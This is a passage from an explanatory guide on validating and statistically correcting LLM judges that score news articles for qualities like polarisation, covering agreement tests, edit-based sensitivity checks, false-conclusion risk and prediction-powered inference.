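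The test also requires each rater to rate many texts, while a newspaper may have hundreds of subscribers who each rate only a few articles. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each text and calculates Krippendorff's alpha, then replaces one of the three with the judge's rating and calculates alpha again. It repeats this on 300 random resamples of the texts. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than a tenth of the human disagreement (1 − alpha) in at least 95% of the resamples.

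For example, three people's ratings of persuasiveness, a subjective quality, had an alpha of 0.31, so a judge could lower it by at most 0.1 × 0.69, or about 0.07, to 0.24. All 11 judges lowered it by more than that. The best brought it down to 0.18, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, brought it down to 0.06.

Across 20 collections of texts, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 cases with one standard prompt, and in 95 when each judge could use whichever of several prompts worked best. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best prompt on the same data they used for the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 collections with at least one prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra passed on 8 of 17, the same as Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, although the open models had one more kind of prompt to try.

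Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2. The test's allowance grows as people disagree more, and in their simulations a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. In POLAR, a collection of texts labelled for polarisation, the English labels would meet the 0.2 threshold with a kappa of 0.39, but the Burmese labels, at 0.13, would not. If readers can't agree at all, the quality needs a better definition before their ratings are used to test a judge.

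A pass also means only that the judge reflects what raters have in common. In another simulation, a larger and a smaller group of raters saw the texts differently, and a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. If the newspaper's subscribers are mostly drivers, a judge could pass while misreading what cyclists find contemptuous. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, which requires at least three ratings per article from drivers and three from cyclists.

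### Checking subgroups and keeping the judge fixed

The judge's errors can differ between kinds of article as well as between kinds of reader. Suppose it scores transport stories 1.5 points higher than readers do and education stories 0.2 points higher. It will then rate transport coverage as 1.3 points more polarising than education coverage even if readers see no difference. A random sample of 200 articles may include only 20 about transport. If the judge's errors on those 20 have a standard deviation of 1.5, the estimate of its average error on transport stories is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way. A newspaper that plans to compare topics should have readers rate extra articles on each.

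Norman and colleagues drew up a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" from their comparison of 21 judges. It has five steps:

1. Report chance-corrected agreement, such as Cohen's kappa, alongside the share of exact matches.
2. Show each pair of texts in both orders and measure position bias.
3. Run the evaluation at least three times, with the temperature at zero and stored replies switched off.
4. Test the judge on at least two public collections, one based on preferences and one with correct answers.
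5. If the judge's agreement with itself exceeds 0.95, check that its position bias is below 10 percentage points before calling it reliable.

These checks take little effort, and a judge that fails them isn't worth showing to readers. But they suit comparisons of pairs better than single scores, and the limit in the fifth step is loose enough to let the order of the texts decide about a fifth of the verdicts, or more. More importantly, no step calls for human ratings of the quality the user cares about, so a judge could pass all five on chatbot answers and still be unable to recognise contempt in a news report.

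The first step is also open to dispute. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves out kappa because its labels are deliberately lopsided, and on such labels kappa can be very low even when raters nearly always agree. One of the statistics it reports instead is PABAK, which for two labels equals twice the share of agreement minus one. But PABAK can be high for a judge that always gives the more common label. In the earlier example, a judge and a person agreed on 85 of 100 articles, which gives a kappa of 0.31 and a PABAK of 0.70. A judge that called every article polarising without reading it would agree with the person on 87 and get a higher PABAK, 0.74. It is safest to publish the full table of counts, so that anyone can calculate either statistic.

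The results of these checks apply only to the model and prompt tested. The newspaper should record the exact model version, wording, scale and any examples, and repeat the comparison with readers when one of these changes. This includes model upgrades, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored Brazilian essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5 did. Yang and colleagues compared different sizes of one model and successive releases of another, and they warn against drawing general rules for choosing judges from their results until someone has tested other subjects and languages.

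The model can also change without the newspaper's knowledge, because companies sometimes update hosted models silently, as Norman and colleagues note. To detect this, the newspaper can set aside 50 articles and have the judge score them again every month. Since the articles stay the same, a rise in their average score from 5.5 to 6.1 would mean that the judge has changed. The newspaper would need new ratings from readers to tell whether the judge had improved.

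### Edits that should and shouldn't change the score

A judge can also agree with readers for the wrong reasons. Suppose the newspaper's most contemptuous articles are opinion columns, and its columnists often use exclamation marks. A judge that responds to exclamation marks will match readers quite well, but it will miss contempt that a reporter expresses in sober prose.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* shows how well such shortcuts can work. Its program used only the surface form of the answers, yet matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes. People agreed with one another about 81% of the time, excluding ties, which leaves only about 14 percentage points for a judge to show that it understood the answers. Attempts to remove a shortcut can also create a new one. RewardBench's designers tried to ensure that the preferred answer was never the longer one, so picking the shorter answer is right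 for 59.7% of the pairs.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose editing texts and watching the verdict. A valid judge has to pass on both sides:

S = P(verdict stays the same, given an edit that leaves the quality unchanged)

R = P(verdict changes, given an edit that changes the quality)

Moving "on Tuesday" to the start of the first sentence in the Harbour Street paragraph should not change the polarisation score, but adding that the street's drivers are "too lazy to walk" should raise it. Neither S nor R means much without the other, because a judge that gives every article a 6 has a perfect S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its verdict after every edit has an R of 1 and an S of 0. Most research on bias in judges, including tests of order and padding, measures only S.

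In their own test, judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim, for example from one river basin to all basins. Others made it more confident by removing a word like "may". Harmless edits changed the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses. Three people who didn't know which sentence had been edited decided whether each edit had strengthened the claim, and the researchers kept only the edits that worked as intended.

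The seven judges averaged 0.945 for S and 0.319 for R. They ignored nearly all the harmless edits but missed about two-thirds of the real ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561. The judges noticed 38% of the edits that widened a claim, 26% of those that made it more confident, and 21% of those that removed a hedge. A judge of polarisation might have a similar weakness, because a reporter can present an allegation as fact by deleting a single word.

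The 0.319 depends partly on the cut-off the researchers used to turn each judge's graded scores into verdicts. They set it so that the judge ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits, and a looser cut-off would have let the judges catch more of the real changes. The seven judges were also mostly small or inexpensive models, so leading models may do better. The 0.945 may overstate how steady the judges are, because the researchers had to drop the two kinds of harmless edit that added length. They dropped them because the human raters couldn't agree on whether extra detail left a claim unchanged.

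The newspaper can run the same test on a few dozen of its own articles. Readers have to confirm that each edit has its intended effect, because harmless edits are hard to write. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences, it added phrases like "as is well known", which strengthen a claim.

### How a judge's errors lead to false conclusions

Researchers usually use scores to answer a broader question, such as whether one newspaper is more polarising than another or whether coverage became more hostile after an election. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often AI labels lead to the wrong answer to questions like these.

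They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science, including humour, political ideology, hate speech and the framing of news. For each task they already had human labels. They then had 18 models, from small open ones up to GPT-4o, label the same texts with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. Finally, they tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They fitted the same equation once with the human labels and once with each set of AI labels:

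ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + βx

Here p is the chance that a text has the label, x is 1 for one group of texts and 0 for the other, and β is the difference between the groups. A conclusion counted as wrong if the AI labels produced a significant difference that the human labels didn't (a false positive), missed one that they did (a false negative), or reversed its direction. The overall risk gives equal weight to questions with and without a real difference:

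risk = (false positives + false negatives + reversals) / 2

For GPT-4o the risk was (26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2, or 31%. For the smallest models it reached 50%, hardly better than the 53% from labelling texts at random. The risk also varied by task, from as low as 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on ideology and framing, the tasks closest to polarisation.

In one task, some labels led to the wrong conclusion half the time despite an F1 score of 93%. This can happen because accuracy measures only how many errors a judge makes, and a comparison between groups also depends on which group the errors fall in. Suppose 20% of 1,000 articles about drivers and 20% of 1,000 articles about cyclists contain contempt. A judge labels every article about drivers correctly but wrongly finds contempt in 140 of the articles about cyclists. Its overall accuracy is 93%, yet it reports contempt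 in 34% of the cyclist articles and 20% of the driver articles. This difference is highly statistically significant, but it comes entirely from the judge's errors.

Passing the alternative annotator test didn't guarantee correct conclusions either, because a judge may agree with people as closely as another person does on most texts and still make its errors mainly in one group.

Models with better benchmark results tended to have lower risk. The average risk was about 30% for models that scored above 50% on MMLU-Pro, and close to 50% for those that scored below 20%. As with judging in general, the gain was smaller among stronger models. The risk was 37% for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 32% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Models much stronger than GPT-4o have since appeared, and they may do better.

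Part of the measured risk probably comes from chance rather than from the models. If a difference is only just significant with human labels, changing a handful of labels can make it non-significant, and the risk was highest for such borderline results. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which raters disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as free of error, so their study can't show how often a second group of people would have reached a different conclusion from the first. However, the estimates changed little in their robustness checks, and strong effects sometimes disappeared or reversed too.

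A researcher who wants a particular result can usually get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt found a significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%. This is another reason to fix the model and prompt in advance. If the newspaper tries several judges, it should report the results from all of them.

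### Correcting an average with human ratings

The ratings that the newspaper collected to test its judge can also correct the judge's results. Suppose the judge's scores for all 10,000 articles average 6.0. On the 200 articles that readers rated, the judge averages 6.1 and the readers 5.4, so the judge scores 0.7 too high. Prediction-powered inference subtracts this error from the overall average:

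corrected average = 6.0 + (5.4 − 6.1) = 5.3

The judge scored the 200 randomly sampled articles 0.1 higher than the full set, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly more polarising. The calculation adjusts for this, so the result is slightly below the readers' own 5.4.

The correction also makes the estimate more precise than the readers' ratings alone. Its standard error is roughly

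√( variance of judge's scores / N + variance of judge's errors / n )

with N = 10,000 articles and n = 200. Suppose that both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 2 and that their correlation is 0.72, as for GPT-4o mini's polarisation scores. The judge's errors then have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the corrected average is 5.3, give or take 0.21. The readers' average alone would be 5.4, give or take 0.28. The uncorrected judge would give 6.0, give or take 0.04, which looks far more precise and is wrong.

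Simple subtraction can backfire with a bad judge. If both sets of scores are equally spread out and their correlation is below 0.5, the judge's errors vary more than the readers' ratings do, and the correction adds noise. Later versions of the method give the judge less weight when it is less reliable. With the best weight and a very large number of articles, n human ratings become as informative as

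n / (1 − r²)

ratings, where r is the correlation between the judge and the readers.

| Correlation with readers | What 200 rated articles are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 220 |
| 0.65 | 346 |
| 0.72 | 415 |
| 0.90 | 1,053 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.3 therefore adds almost nothing, however many articles it scores. The newspaper also has a practical reason to prefer a judge with a correlation of 0.90 to one with 0.72, because it would need hundreds fewer articles rated.

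Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to relationships between variables, such as whether polarisation rose over time. It replaces each article's score with

judge's score + (readers' score − judge's score) / π

for articles that readers rated, where π is the chance that an article was chosen for rating. Articles without ratings keep the judge's score. With 200 of 10,000 articles chosen at random, π is 0.02. If the judge gives an article a 7 and readers give it a 6, its new score is 7 − 1/0.02, or −43. This is absurd as a description of one article, but each rated article stands in for 50, and the new scores for all 10,000 average 5.3 again. The researcher then uses them in the analysis in place of the judge's scores. Readers don't have to rate every kind of article equally often. The newspaper could oversample transport stories, as long as it knows π for each article and π is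 never zero.

For yes-or-no labels, another approach is to estimate the judge's error rates. If a share θ of the articles really contains contempt, the share that the judge flags should be

flagged = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ

where TPR is the share of contemptuous articles that the judge catches and FPR is the share of the others that it flags by mistake. If it catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% and flags 24% of all articles, then θ = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. The weakness of this method is that a small human sample gives shaky error rates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate all three numbers together and keep the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This accepts a small bias in return for less noise. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with the alternatives,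 and a version that allowed for different error rates at different levels of the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%.

All of these methods correct totals, averages and relationships. An editor can't use them to determine whether a particular article is polarising. Subtracting 0.7 from every score would fix the average but leave the articles in the same order, so any ranking errors would remain.

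### What correction costs

Ludwig and colleagues make the strongest case for these methods. They argue that without a validation sample, nobody can know how large a model's errors are or what pattern they follow. Strong benchmark results can't replace that sample, they argue, because models fail on tasks where people wouldn't. For example, one model could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. In their examples from finance and politics, changing the model or the prompt's wording changed the size of an estimated effect and sometimes its direction. With a validation sample, researchers can correct for the errors without knowing their cause, and the corrected estimate is often more precise than one based on the human ratings alone.

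Baumann and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Adding human labels to the AI ones without correction left the false positive rate at 30% to 38%. Correction lowered it, and one method reached the intended 5% with only 100 human labels. But correction also raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by as much as 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. On average, analysing 1,000 human labels alone worked best, with an overall risk of error of about 20%.

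Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the collections. Many collections in Baumann and colleagues' study were small, and human labels could cover as much as 70% of the texts, so a judge could add little information. By the same reasoning as in the table above, a judge with a correlation of 0.72 would make 700 human ratings as informative as about 1,450 in a very large collection, but only about 830 in a collection of 1,000. Correction also missed some real differences that the uncorrected labels found, partly because the uncorrected labels found more differences of every kind, including false ones.

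The right choice therefore depends on the size of the archive and on which mistake would be worse. A newspaper with 10,000 articles and a fairly good judge would probably gain from correction. A researcher with 600 articles may do better by having people rate them all. Someone who wants to accuse a rival paper of growing more hostile should care most about false positives, and so should use corrected scores or human ratings alone. For finding topics that deserve a closer look, uncorrected scores may be good enough, because someone will read the articles before drawing conclusions.

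If the newspaper wants its engagement judge to predict clicks instead of ratings, it needs one more safeguard. The training data may include the outcomes, which would make the model look more accurate on old articles than on new ones. Ludwig and colleagues call this training leakage and recommend testing a fixed version of a model on texts published after its training data ends. For headlines, that would mean running new experiments instead of relying on Upworthy's, which have been public for years.
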